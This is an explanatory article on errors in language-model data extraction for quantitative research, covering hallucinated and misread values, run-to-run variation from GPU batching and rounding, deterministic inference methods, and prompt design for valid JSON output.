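# Hallucination and run-to-run variation in language-model data extraction for quantitative analysis

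## How text becomes data, and how extraction goes wrong

Language-model data extraction means using a large language model (a program that generates text piece by piece, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude) to turn documents into tables of values. Companies use it to load invoices and medical records into databases, and finance researchers use it to build variables from annual reports. The values are then used in regressions, forecasts, trading signals or audits. The method can produce different values from the same document on different runs, and a wrong value can look exactly like a correct one.

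### From filing to regression

Suppose an economist wants to know whether companies with more debt invest less in the following year. The economist has 10,000 annual reports of US companies (Form 10-K, which public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC) and needs each company's long-term debt. An *extraction pipeline* does the reading. It sends each filing to a model, parses the reply into fields and passes the fields to the analysis, which here is the regression

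investment = a + b × log(debt) + error.

Whatever the economist concludes about debt and investment rests on the estimate of b, and so on 10,000 numbers that nobody has read.

*From Prompt to Variable* (Gun, 2026) ran 15,600 10-K filings through four model configurations and used the results in regressions on financial distress. Extraction can fail before the model starts, because pipelines often send only part of a filing, and the model cannot extract a number from text it doesn't receive. In a companion study of debt covenants, *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) used keyword rules to select passages, which contained a median of about 12% of a document's characters.

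Along with the text, the model receives an instruction and a *schema*, a formal description of the fields, types and nesting that the output must have. For an invented tool maker, the text might be:

> (Dollars in millions.) Net sales rose to $412.6 in fiscal 2025 from $389.1 in fiscal 2024. Long-term debt at year-end was $150.0, down from $175.0 a year earlier.

The economist wants the answer in whole dollars and in JSON, a plain-text format for named values. The correct record is:

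```
{"fiscal_year": 2025, "net_sales": 412600000,
 "long_term_debt": 150000000, "rd_expense": null}
```

The research and development field is `null` because the passage gives no figure for it. The schema for this record would include the line `"long_term_debt": {"type": ["integer", "null"]}`, which allows only a whole number or an explicit blank. Real schemas can be much larger. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a set of test documents with hand-made answers, uses a schema with 369 fields for SEC filings.

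### How the model writes a record

The model writes the record one *token*, or short chunk of text, at a time. The number 150000000 might take three tokens (`150`, `000` and `000`). At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After `"long_term_debt":` it might give 0.90 to `150`, 0.08 to `175` (last year's figure) and 0.02 to `null`. The software then samples, which means it draws one token at random according to these probabilities. If all 10,000 filings had these odds, about 1,000 of them would get a wrong debt figure or none.

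*Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the draw is. AWS's *Request and Response*, the documentation for calling Claude models through Amazon's cloud, gives a range from 0 to 1 and a default of 1. The usual formula replaces each probability p with p^(1/T), then rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change, and at T = 0.5 the 0.90 in the example rises to about 0.99. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Temperature zero therefore means *greedy decoding*, in which the model always chooses the most likely token, here `150`.

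Greedy decoding, which in theory gives the same output every time, often doesn't in practice because of how servers process requests. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, found that the GPT-5.6 models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reject this setting. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 can include a temperature, but it has no effect. An analyst can easily believe that a setting applied when it didn't. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, reports that the logs of one experiment recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models although the requests had left the setting out.

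Greedy decoding also picks the most likely token, which may be wrong. Suppose a confusing table layout leads the model to assign a probability of 0.55 to `175`, last year's debt, and 0.40 to `150`, the correct figure. Greedy decoding then returns `175` on every run, while sampling at T = 1 would return `150` in about 40% of runs.

Once the reply is complete, a parser tries to read it and a validator compares it with the schema. Verma's pipeline uses a common arrangement. The prompt states the schema, and a Python library called Pydantic checks the reply. If the check fails, the program sends the request again with the error message attached, up to three more times. Replies that pass become rows in the table.

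### Five faulty records

The tool maker's two sentences of text leave room for most of what goes wrong.

| Fault | What the reply contains | Does the program stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | `"rd_expense": null,}` with a stray comma before the brace | Yes |
| Omission | `"long_term_debt": null` | No |
| Hallucinated value | `"rd_expense": 18500000` | No |
| Misread value | `"long_term_debt": 150000` (wrong unit) or `175000000` (wrong year) | No |
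| Right value, wrong field | `"net_sales": 150000000, "long_term_debt": 412600000` | No |

Only the parse failure produces an error. The other four replies are *schema-valid*, meaning that they parse and match the schema. They go into the regression, except for the `null`, which drops the company from it. Ferguson and colleagues distinguish a field that holds a value, a field that is explicitly null and a field that is absent from the output. A validator will catch an omission if the field is absent and the schema requires it, but it cannot detect that a null should have been a number.

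**Failures that stop the program** have varied causes, and many have little to do with understanding the document. Ferguson and colleagues made 210 extraction attempts with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly from late 2025, and 103 produced no usable record. In 41 cases the reply was empty. Another 31 replies had a trailing comma like the one in the table, 20 of them on SEC filings. Anthropic's interface, which had a 100-page limit, rejected 20 attempts (ten credit agreements, each sent to two Claude models). Nine replies broke off in the middle, and two requests exceeded the model's length limit. In Verma's tests, which used smaller schemas and newer models, the most common fault was a "code fence", a line of three backticks that chat models often put around code and that a strict JSON parser can't read.

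A rejected record may still hold the right value. For an entity named after its street address, a model returned `888_7th_avenue`, which is faithful to the name but failed validation because one of Verma's schemas required identifiers to begin with a letter. A parse error can also hide a second fault. When Verma stripped the code fences from 681 rejected replies, only 48% passed validation.

An extracted figure can be wrong even when its source quotation passes an automatic check. *Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026), the closest real counterpart to the running example, tested ten small open models on extracting figures from 90 recent SEC filings. Each answer had to come with a page number and a word-for-word quotation containing the figure, and a program checked both. Across the ten models, 944 answers passed every check but were wrong, even though the pages contained the correct answer. Of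 these, 57% had the right digits at the wrong scale or in the wrong unit, 30% came from another period or column of the right line, and 13% were some other item. For example, one question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives over the nine months to September 2025. The model quoted the correct line, which contains four numbers, but returned −2,874 from that line instead of the correct 3,145. Nandula separately counted 73 invented answers that passed the checks on questions whose answer was absent from the pages.

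Other classifications of errors on financial documents are similar. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark built on SEC filings, has categories for errors in units and scale, the wrong fiscal period, and mistaking one metric for another. Scale errors are especially dangerous in a regression. Reading millions as thousands changes log(debt) by about 6.9 (the natural log of 1,000), which is more than the true difference of 4.6 between a company with $50 million of debt and one with $5 billion.

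Researchers define "hallucination" differently. Ferguson and colleagues reserve it for a value returned where the source has none, and they count a misread number as an accuracy error. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) uses it for wrong values inside valid JSON generally. In one of its examples, a meeting transcript gave a target market of "15 to 35 years" and a model returned "25 to 35". Here, *hallucinated value* has the narrower meaning of a value returned for a field that the source does not support.

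Singh and colleagues also supply the standard measure, *value accuracy*, which is the share of expected fields whose value matches the correct one. The tool maker's record with sales and debt swapped scores 2 out of 4, though its structure is perfect. The score depends on the matching rule. Singh and colleagues require an exact match, so "United States" is wrong where the answer key has "American".

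A pipeline can turn a visible extraction failure into one that looks like valid data. Khatchadourian's program sorted financial cases into three labels, and when its parser found no label in the model's reply, it filled in the last one on the list. The saved records don't show which labels came from the model and which from the parser. An analyst can make the same mistake with missing values. In Gun's pipeline, the reply for the chipmaker Skyworks Solutions contained an economic shock that passed its checks, but the program rejected the whole reply because four of its 32 risk-factor quotations failed theirs. The shock is therefore missing from the data. An analyst who codes missing values as zero would falsely record that Skyworks had reported no shock, and that zero would look the same as a correct one.

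### Repeatable, schema-valid, correct

An output is repeatable if sending the same input to the same model with the same settings produces it again. It is correct if its values match the source. An output can be repeatable, correct or schema-valid without being either of the others.

A model's output can be repeatable, schema-valid or correct without being either of the other two. If every run on the tool maker's filing returns JSON with the same stray comma and last year's debt of 175000000, the output is perfectly repeatable, but it is invalid and wrong. If one run gives 175000000 and the next gives 412600000, both in clean JSON, the output is only schema-valid. If the model always states the correct figure, $150.0 million, but in a sentence that is worded differently each time, the parser rejects it.

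Experiments have found many errors that repeat across runs. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a fixed table of gene statistics and ran each task ten times. On one task, picking the top 20 genes from a set of borderline cases, each model returned the same selection on every run. Overlap with the reference answer (genes in both lists, divided by genes in either) was 1.00 for Gemini 3, 0.14 for GPT-5.2 and zero for Claude Opus 4.5. On another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table, and the invented names recurred from run to run. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports the same pattern in legal documents. Of the answers that stayed the same across all twelve requests for a label, 17 were wrong for one system and six for another.

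*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning over patient records, divides the share of cases on which all runs agree into the share on which they are all correct and the share on which they all give the same wrong answer. Telling the two apart requires a set of known correct answers, no matter how many runs are made.

Even "repeatable" is unclear until someone states what has to repeat and over how many runs. Two replies that list the same fields in different orders differ as text but give the same row in the table. Khatchadourian calculates that if a system gives one label with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73% of the time and eight runs about 43%. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of data analysis by language models, accordingly scores validity (the right columns, types and ranges) separately from consistency across runs.

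People who build and use these pipelines disagree about how to deal with unreliable output. Some want to fix the inference, meaning the computation that turns a prompt into tokens. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* calls reproducibility "a bedrock of scientific progress" and treats varying output as a fault whose cause engineers can find and remove. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) seeks "audit-ready consistency" for banks. Others want to fix the specification. Verma uses failed records to diagnose whether to change the parser, the schema or the message that goes back to the model on a retry. A third approach is to accept error and measure it. Gun writes every extracted value as the researcher's target value plus an error, part of which all the models in a pipeline may share. Gun also argues that the pipeline's rules are as much a part of the variable's definition as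 the model and the prompt are.

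## The case for making model output repeatable

Suppose a referee reruns the economist's pipeline on the same 10,000 filings and finds that 200 debt figures differ from the originals. The referee can't tell whether the economist altered the data, the provider updated the model or the server produced different text this time. When the economist edits the prompt while developing the pipeline, some values change because of the edit and others would have changed anyway, and the economist can't tell which are which. People who want to make inference repeatable aim to remove this uncertainty by eliminating the run-to-run variation.

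Repeatable output also matters for auditing. *LLM Output Drift*, from IBM's financial services group, argues that banks must be able to reproduce an automated decision for a regulator months or years later. It adds that re-checking every changed output uses up the staff time that automation was meant to save. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) also says that repeatable output makes it easier to isolate faults that appear only when a server handles particular combinations of requests.

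### From rounding to a different answer

Computers keep only a limited number of digits. Thinking Machines illustrates this with arithmetic that keeps three significant digits, in which 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Since every addition rounds, the order of the additions can change the total. Take the numbers 1,230, 4 and 4:

```
left to right:   1230 + 4 = 1234 -> 1230
                 1230 + 4 = 1234 -> 1230
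small ones first:   4 + 4 = 8
                 1230 + 8 = 1238 -> 1240
```

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit number format with between two and three significant decimal digits. At this precision, the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next number above 1 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes first, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1.0. In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same result.

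The order of addition depends on how a server divides its work. Most of a model's computation consists of long sums, often of thousands of products each, which a graphics processor (GPU) computes with small programs called kernels. To keep the processor's many cores busy, the server handles requests from several users together in a *batch*. A large batch provides enough sums for each core to compute whole ones, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds the partial results. In the example above, a single core working from left to right gets 1,230. Two cores, one holding the 1,230 and the other adding the two 4s, get 1,240.

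The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The economist cannot see or control this, so the server can process the same filing with slightly different arithmetic on a busy afternoon than on a quiet night. A kernel has *batch invariance* if a request's numerical result does not depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Most standard kernels lack this property.

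Caching can have a similar effect. Servers often store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt starts the same way. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, point out that how much of a prompt comes from the cache also changes how the software groups the additions. This probably happens often in extraction pipelines, because they tend to send the same instructions and schema before every document.

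A model's answers vary between runs because the server processes a different set of requests each time. The kernels that generate text normally combine partial results in a fixed order, whichever core finishes first, so a server that received exactly the same requests in the same batches would return exactly the same answers. A popular alternative explanation, which Yuan and colleagues give, is that a GPU runs thousands of operations in parallel threads, the threads finish in an unpredictable order, and the numbers are supposedly added as they arrive. Thinking Machines quotes their passage to dispute it. It multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit, which would be very unlikely if the finishing order mattered.

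Output can vary even when a prompt is the only one in its batch. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent one prompt, by itself, to Qwen3-8B on an H100 GPU and got different texts. The variation stopped when they turned off the default attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library. (Attention relates each token to the ones before it.) At the 280th token, one candidate token's score had moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another candidate ahead. In the BF16 number format, numbers of that size are 0.125 apart, so a difference of one rounding step changed the text.

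### When a tiny difference changes a token

Most rounding differences don't change the output, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token and that token stays the same. They can change it when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Under another hardware configuration, "have" was more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%.

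Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured how often a model's two most likely next tokens are nearly tied. They define the gap between the two as the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and count a token as exposed if the rounding difference is larger than the gap. Across 2.6 million generated tokens, the typical gap was large, between 4 and 19 depending on the model. But about 1% of tokens had a gap below 0.1, meaning that the leading token was at most 1.11 times as likely as the runner-up. Moving a model from one type of GPU to another in BF16 typically shifted the gap by 0.063.

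These numbers can help identify which extracted values are likely to change between runs. For the tool maker's debt, the model assigned a probability of 0.90 to the correct `150` and 0.08 to last year's `175`. The gap is 2.4, nearly 40 times the typical shift, so greedy decoding should return `150` every time. If the probabilities were 0.48 and 0.47, the gap would be only 0.02 and the figure could change from run to run. So if a debt figure varies under greedy decoding, the model probably assigned almost equal probabilities to two candidates.

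Longer outputs are also more likely to change between runs. If each token has a chance p of flipping, the chance that at least one of L tokens flips is 1 − (1 − p)^L. With p at one in 1,000, a 50-token record changes about 5% of the time, and a reply that begins with 2,000 tokens of reasoning changes about 86% of the time. Cooper and colleagues used this formula with their measured gaps and shifts to predict how many answers would differ. Their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rate, which is close for such a simple model.

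Once one token flips, the two texts usually diverge quickly, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. Gond and colleagues ran 350 chat requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then again under realistic traffic, and compared the first 512 tokens of each pair of outputs. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but in most pairs the second difference came almost immediately after the first.

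### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines published the best-known demonstration in September 2025. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. There were 80 distinct versions of the reply, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times. All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, after the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

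Thinking Machines then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which always add numbers in the same order. Its attention kernels, for example, cut the earlier text into pieces of a fixed length, so a thousand earlier tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Standard software might use four pieces of 250 at one moment and a different number of pieces at the next, depending on how busy the server is. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical. This is strong evidence for the batch explanation, because the model, prompt and temperature stayed the same and only the kernels changed.

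The fix made the model slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Doubling the running time would hardly matter to an economist who runs an open model once over 10,000 filings, but it could force a company that serves millions of users to buy far more hardware.

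Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, have since added deterministic modes. Gond and colleagues found that deterministic mode reduced the number of tokens SGLang processed per second by 24% to 36%. It can also slow responses for users who didn't request repeatability. With 11 requests running together, SGLang produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, SGLang had to run the whole batch through the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens per second.

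Their own system, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed and, every few dozen tokens, checks the latest stretch by recomputing it in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order. If the tokens match, it releases them. Otherwise, it keeps the text up to the last match, takes the next token from the recomputation and continues from there. Only the requests that need repeatability go through this check. In the example with 11 requests, the system produced 911 tokens per second. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the standard kernels and pads the batches to a fixed shape.

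The latest work has reduced the slowdown much further. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation enters when the serving software picks a kernel according to batch size. Their system, Detent, fixes that choice before serving starts. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, while the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Detent must be tuned for the expected traffic to achieve this speed. In one case, settings tuned for short chats took more than four times as long on long documents as settings tuned for those documents.

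Xin and colleagues also tested how often a difference in text leads to a different answer. They ran two models on 1,319 school mathematics problems, using a standard server at three levels of load.

| Model | Problems whose text changed with load | Problems whose final answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

The changes for better and worse nearly cancelled out, leaving each model's accuracy within 0.3 percentage points, so a researcher who looked only at average accuracy would have missed them. Qi and colleagues found a similar rate of change on a task closer to extraction, in which a model fills in the name and arguments of a software function. Changing the other requests in the batch altered 2 of 188 function calls. If debt figures changed at these rates, the economist would see between 100 and 250 differences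 in 10,000 filings, but mathematics problems and function calls are only a rough guide to long financial documents.

### Repeating a result on other machines

A referee will probably not have the economist's hardware, and batch-invariant kernels alone don't make two types of GPU produce the same output. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on mathematics and programming problems. They used greedy decoding throughout and ran the models in 12 configurations that varied the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size.

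The worst case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long reasoning before it answers. On problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 configurations was 9.15 percentage points in BF16 and zero in FP32. The set has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is about three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. Qwen2.5-7B, which doesn't write such long reasoning, had a standard deviation of 1.71 points on the AIME problems.

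More digits help because smaller rounding errors are less likely to exceed the gap between two tokens' scores. But FP32 numbers use twice as much memory as 16-bit ones, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast using three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on three types of Nvidia GPU (A100, L40S and H100). In ordinary BF16, the output differed between at least one pair of GPUs on 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. With LayerCast, it differed on at most 0.51%.

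It did not reach zero everywhere, and Cooper and colleagues explain why more precision alone can't guarantee that it will. The share of exposed tokens falls in proportion to the rounding error, so each tenfold increase in precision still leaves about a tenth of the flips. Their alternative, ReproFuse, sets the order of additions based only on the shape of the calculation and uses only operations whose results an international standard defines exactly. This made the outputs of the model's linear layers, which do most of its arithmetic, bit-for-bit identical on all three GPUs. ReproFuse was also 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

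Only one of 12 combinations of model and test still showed a difference between GPUs. The difference occurred on a single problem and didn't change the final answer. Cooper and colleagues traced it to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't cover. They used hardware from only one manufacturer, so whether the method works on other manufacturers' hardware is an open question.

Their experiments also revealed a cause unrelated to arithmetic. The standard prompt template for Llama-3.2 inserts the date, so runs that continued past midnight sent the model a different prompt. As a result, up to 37.6% of the outputs appeared to differ between GPUs. An analyst could easily blame the hardware, but saving the exact text the model received, with every template filled in, would show the real cause.

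### Are smaller models more consistent?

*LLM Output Drift* reports a striking pattern and draws a strong conclusion from it. The study ran five models on three tasks: answering questions about bank filings, writing a client summary in JSON and turning a question into a database query in the language SQL. It made 16 runs for each combination of model, task and temperature, and counted two outputs as the same only if every character matched. These are the results at temperature zero:

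| Model | Where it ran | Filing questions | SQL query | JSON summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Local computer | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | IBM cloud | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | IBM cloud | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | IBM cloud | 56% | 100% | 87.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | IBM cloud | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The study concludes that larger models are inherently less consistent. It recommends models with 7 or 8 billion parameters for all regulated tasks and rates the 120-billion-parameter model as non-compliant.

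The table only partly supports this. Llama-3.3-70B is about nine times the size of Granite-3-8B, yet it was just as consistent on two of the three tasks. Sixteen runs is also a small sample, so the study's 95% confidence interval for a score of 100% extends down to 80.6%. Qwen ran on a local machine and the other four on IBM's cloud, where hardware, kernels and traffic may have differed between models. Granite's perfect score shows that the cloud didn't always cause variation, but the study can't separate the effect of model size from that of the serving system.

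Other experiments are strong evidence against the conclusion that larger models are less repeatable. The models whose output varied so much in tests by Yuan and colleagues all had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Cooper and colleagues found that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave different texts in up to 25% of comparisons, even on the same type of GPU, because the batches differed. In the load test by Xin and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter model's output changed less often than the 30-billion-parameter model's. Most directly, Thinking Machines changed only the kernels and got 1,000 identical replies from a model with 235 billion parameters, nearly twice the size of the model that IBM's study rated non-compliant.

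The GPT-OSS models themselves may still be less consistent. Khatchadourian, an IBM researcher who co-wrote the first study, later ran the smaller GPT-OSS-20B locally on two sets of 50 financial cases, eight times per case, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. It gave the same decision in all eight runs on 86% of the cases in one set and 84% in the other, compared with 100% and 94% for Qwen2.5-7B. The reason may be that GPT-OSS models write out reasoning before they answer, which gives a rounding difference more chances to change a token, but neither study tests this.

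For someone choosing a model, the differences between tasks may be more useful than the ranking by size. Four of the five models repeated their SQL queries perfectly, even at a temperature of 0.2. Answers to questions about filings varied more. A short record in a fixed format should be closer to the SQL case, provided the model doesn't write a long chain of reasoning first.

### What users of hosted models can control

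Most of these remedies require control of the server. An analyst who calls a model through a company's interface can't choose the kernels, the hardware or the other requests in the batch. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report in *GYROval* that hosted services currently don't guarantee determinism. They quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at temperature zero "results will not be fully deterministic".

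| Control | What it fixes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Dated model version | Which model answers | Kernels, hardware and batch size |
| Temperature zero | The rule for choosing a token | The probabilities, through rounding |
| Seed | The random numbers used in sampling | The probabilities, through rounding |
| Saved request | The record of what the model received | Anything on the provider's side |
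| Saved reply | The value that entered the analysis | Whether the model would give it again |

Temperature is becoming less useful as a control because some newer models reject a setting of zero. A pipeline that uses one of these models is subject to whatever randomness the provider applies. Where a provider offers both a general model name and dated versions, a dated version is safer, because the provider can switch the general name to a newer model without any change in the analyst's code.

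A *seed* is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws. It helps less than many users expect, because the probabilities used with those draws can shift between runs. Suppose the software returns `150` if the random number is below the probability of `150`, and the seed always produces 0.9005. If rounding makes that probability 0.901 in one run and 0.900 in the next, the first run returns `150` and the second returns something else, even though `150` is by far the most probable token in both. Khatchadourian therefore advises recording the seed but not relying on it to make a remote service, or even a local one, repeat its output.

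Saving the raw replies gives the most benefit for the least effort. Anyone who has them can rerun the parser and the regression and get the same estimate of b, even after the provider has withdrawn the model. Khatchadourian recommends keeping every attempt, including failed ones, and marking which replies came from retries, because otherwise a later success can hide what happened before it. The full text has to be kept because a hash, a short code computed from the text, can show that a reply changed but not how.

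Whether this is enough depends on what an auditor wants. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) examines which parts of a pipeline must be deterministic to meet a given governance requirement, and what trade-offs this involves. Saved requests and replies are enough to show where a number came from. If someone else must be able to reproduce the number from the filing, the economist needs an open model, a deterministic server and a precise description of the hardware and software. Even Detent guarantees identical output only for the same model on the same deployment with the same settings.

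### The same wrong answer every time

The main objection to the case for repeatability is that repeating an answer does not make it right. Supporters generally accept this, and *LLM Output Drift* states that it measures "repeatability, not correctness". In *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a later test of AI agents in finance, records with systematic omissions still passed a check for agreement between runs.

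A sharper version of the objection is that temperature zero can make errors harder to see. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes this argument about tests of language models, where the goal is to estimate a model's average score. If a model's probabilities of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance of its scores at temperature 1 has two parts. Differences in difficulty between questions contribute 1/12, and the random draws contribute 1/6. A researcher can shrink the second part by asking each question several times and averaging the scores.

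At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its probability of a correct answer was above one half, and always gets it wrong if the probability was below. This removes the random part of the variance, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4, three times what it was, and repeating the questions doesn't reduce it. The average score can also change. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average is 2/3 at temperature 1 and 3/4 at temperature zero. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

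The same thing can happen in extraction, though one difference favors temperature zero. A test is meant to measure how the model behaves, but the economist only wants correct debt figures and doesn't mind if a different setting makes the model more accurate. Suppose 9,000 of the filings are clear, and the model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.90 for each. The other 1,000 have a confusing table like the one described earlier, and the model gives last year's figure a probability of 0.55 and the correct one 0.40.

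| | Wrong among 9,000 clear filings | Wrong among 1,000 confusing filings | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at temperature 1 | about 900 | about 600 | about 1,500 |
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Greedy decoding makes fewer mistakes, but all of them are in the confusing filings, where it returns last year's figure. If companies with falling debt are more likely to use confusing tables, the regression will use debt figures that are too high for those companies. Rerunning the pipeline wouldn't reveal the errors, since every run would return the same 1,000. Sampling several answers per filing at temperature 1 would identify the confusing filings, because their answers would disagree. It wouldn't correct the errors, though, because the most common answer would still usually be last year's figure, and an average of the answers would match neither year.

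Miller argues against lowering the temperature, but output can be repeatable without a low temperature. On a server with batch-invariant kernels and a sampler that uses a fixed random seed, a researcher can sample at temperature 1 and still reproduce every reply. Xin and colleagues did this with three models, and all 512 replies from each model were identical when rerun in different batches. An economist with such a server could extract each debt figure under five seeds, see which filings give conflicting answers, and let a referee reproduce all five extractions. With a hosted model, the economist can still save five samples, but the referee will have to trust the saved copies.

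## The case for better instructions and worked examples

If the prompt doesn't specify the answer format, even a repeatable server can return the same unusable reply every time. Many people who build extraction pipelines therefore work on the prompt before they worry about kernels. They think most parse failures happen because the prompt left something out and the model filled the gap in a way the program didn't expect. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues argue in *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) that small models often fail strict format requirements even though they can solve the task.

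The rejected identifier `888_7th_avenue` in Verma's tests came from a gap in the instructions. Many other names would have passed, such as `building_888_7th_avenue`, which begins with a letter, but the prompt gave no rule for choosing one.

### One prompt in six stages

Suppose the economist starts with a one-line prompt for the tool maker's filing and adds to it in stages. For each stage, the right-hand column gives a faulty reply that the prompt still allows, and the next addition targets that fault.

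| Prompt so far | A faulty reply that is still possible |
|---|---|
| "Extract the financial data from this passage." | `Long-term debt fell to $150.0 million.` |
| + the four field names, "as whole numbers" | `"long_term_debt": 150` |
| + the full schema, with a description of each field | The correct record inside a code fence |
| + "Reply with one JSON object only. No code fences, no commentary." | The schema itself, copied back without values |
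| + one worked example | `"rd_expense": 18500000` |
| + "If the passage gives no figure for a field, return null. Do not estimate." | `"long_term_debt": 175000000` |

Field names stop the model from inventing its own, such as `total_debt`, which the program wouldn't recognize. The type rules out text such as "$150.0 million". But 150 is also a whole number, so the model can still copy the figure without converting it from millions. The schema can prevent this with a description:

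```
"long_term_debt": {"type": ["integer", "null"],
  "description": "Debt at the latest fiscal year-end, in US dollars"}
```

The fourth line targets code fences and the sentence of explanation that models often add. The worked example targets a stranger fault. In Verma's tests, 29 of gpt-4o's 40 rejected replies were the schema definition instead of a record. A completed record should make the difference clear, although Verma didn't test this. The economist might use a passage from another invented company:

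> (In thousands.) Revenue for fiscal 2024 was $88,214. Research and development cost $2,075. Borrowings due after one year were $31,500.

```
{"fiscal_year": 2024, "net_sales": 88214000,
 "long_term_debt": 31500000, "rd_expense": 2075000}
```

The example shows the conversion to dollars. It also answers questions that the economist may not have thought to write rules for, such as whether "revenue" counts as net sales. However, every field in it has a value, which may lead the model to invent a research figure for the tool maker. The last instruction is meant to prevent this, and an example with a missing value can reinforce that instruction. *ExtractGPT* (2023), which extracted product attributes from online listings, used the title of a Quip toothbrush set as an example. The title mentioned no material, so the sample output gave the material as "n/a".

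The finished prompt still can't guarantee the right debt figure. The schema specifies the latest year-end, but a model that misreads the passage can return the previous year's figure in the correct format.

### Rules against code fences

Galeone and colleagues found a case in which one missing rule made every reply unusable. They gave Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, 1,319 school mathematics problems and asked for a JSON object containing the reasoning and the answer. Gemma put every reply in a code fence, so the strict parser rejected all of them, although 88.4% of the answers were right. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did the same thing, and none of its replies were valid although 95.7% of its answers were right.

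The team then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read failed replies and rewrite the prompt. The second version for Gemma asked for "ONLY a raw JSON object" and banned code blocks. On a separate set of problems, the share of replies that were valid and correct rose from zero to about 80%. Across five runs of this process, the final prompts averaged 87.4% for Gemma and 95.2% for GPT-4o on the test problems.

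In another case, failures came from a suggestion in the prompt to write answers to harder problems in LaTeX, a notation for formulas whose commands begin with a backslash. JSON reserves the backslash for special characters, so an answer such as `\sqrt{5}` can make the whole record unreadable. Only 47.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies were valid, and 8.5% were both valid and correct. Requesting plain text such as `sqrt(5)` instead raised these shares to 77.9% and 39.0%.

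The same instruction doesn't work on every model. Verma's standard prompt included the words "no markdown code fences", but Claude Haiku 4.5 still put all 475 of its first replies in a fence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 never did with the same prompt. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), which turned doctors' notes into JSON, found similar differences. DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added a fence, gpt-oss-20b did occasionally, and Mistral never did.

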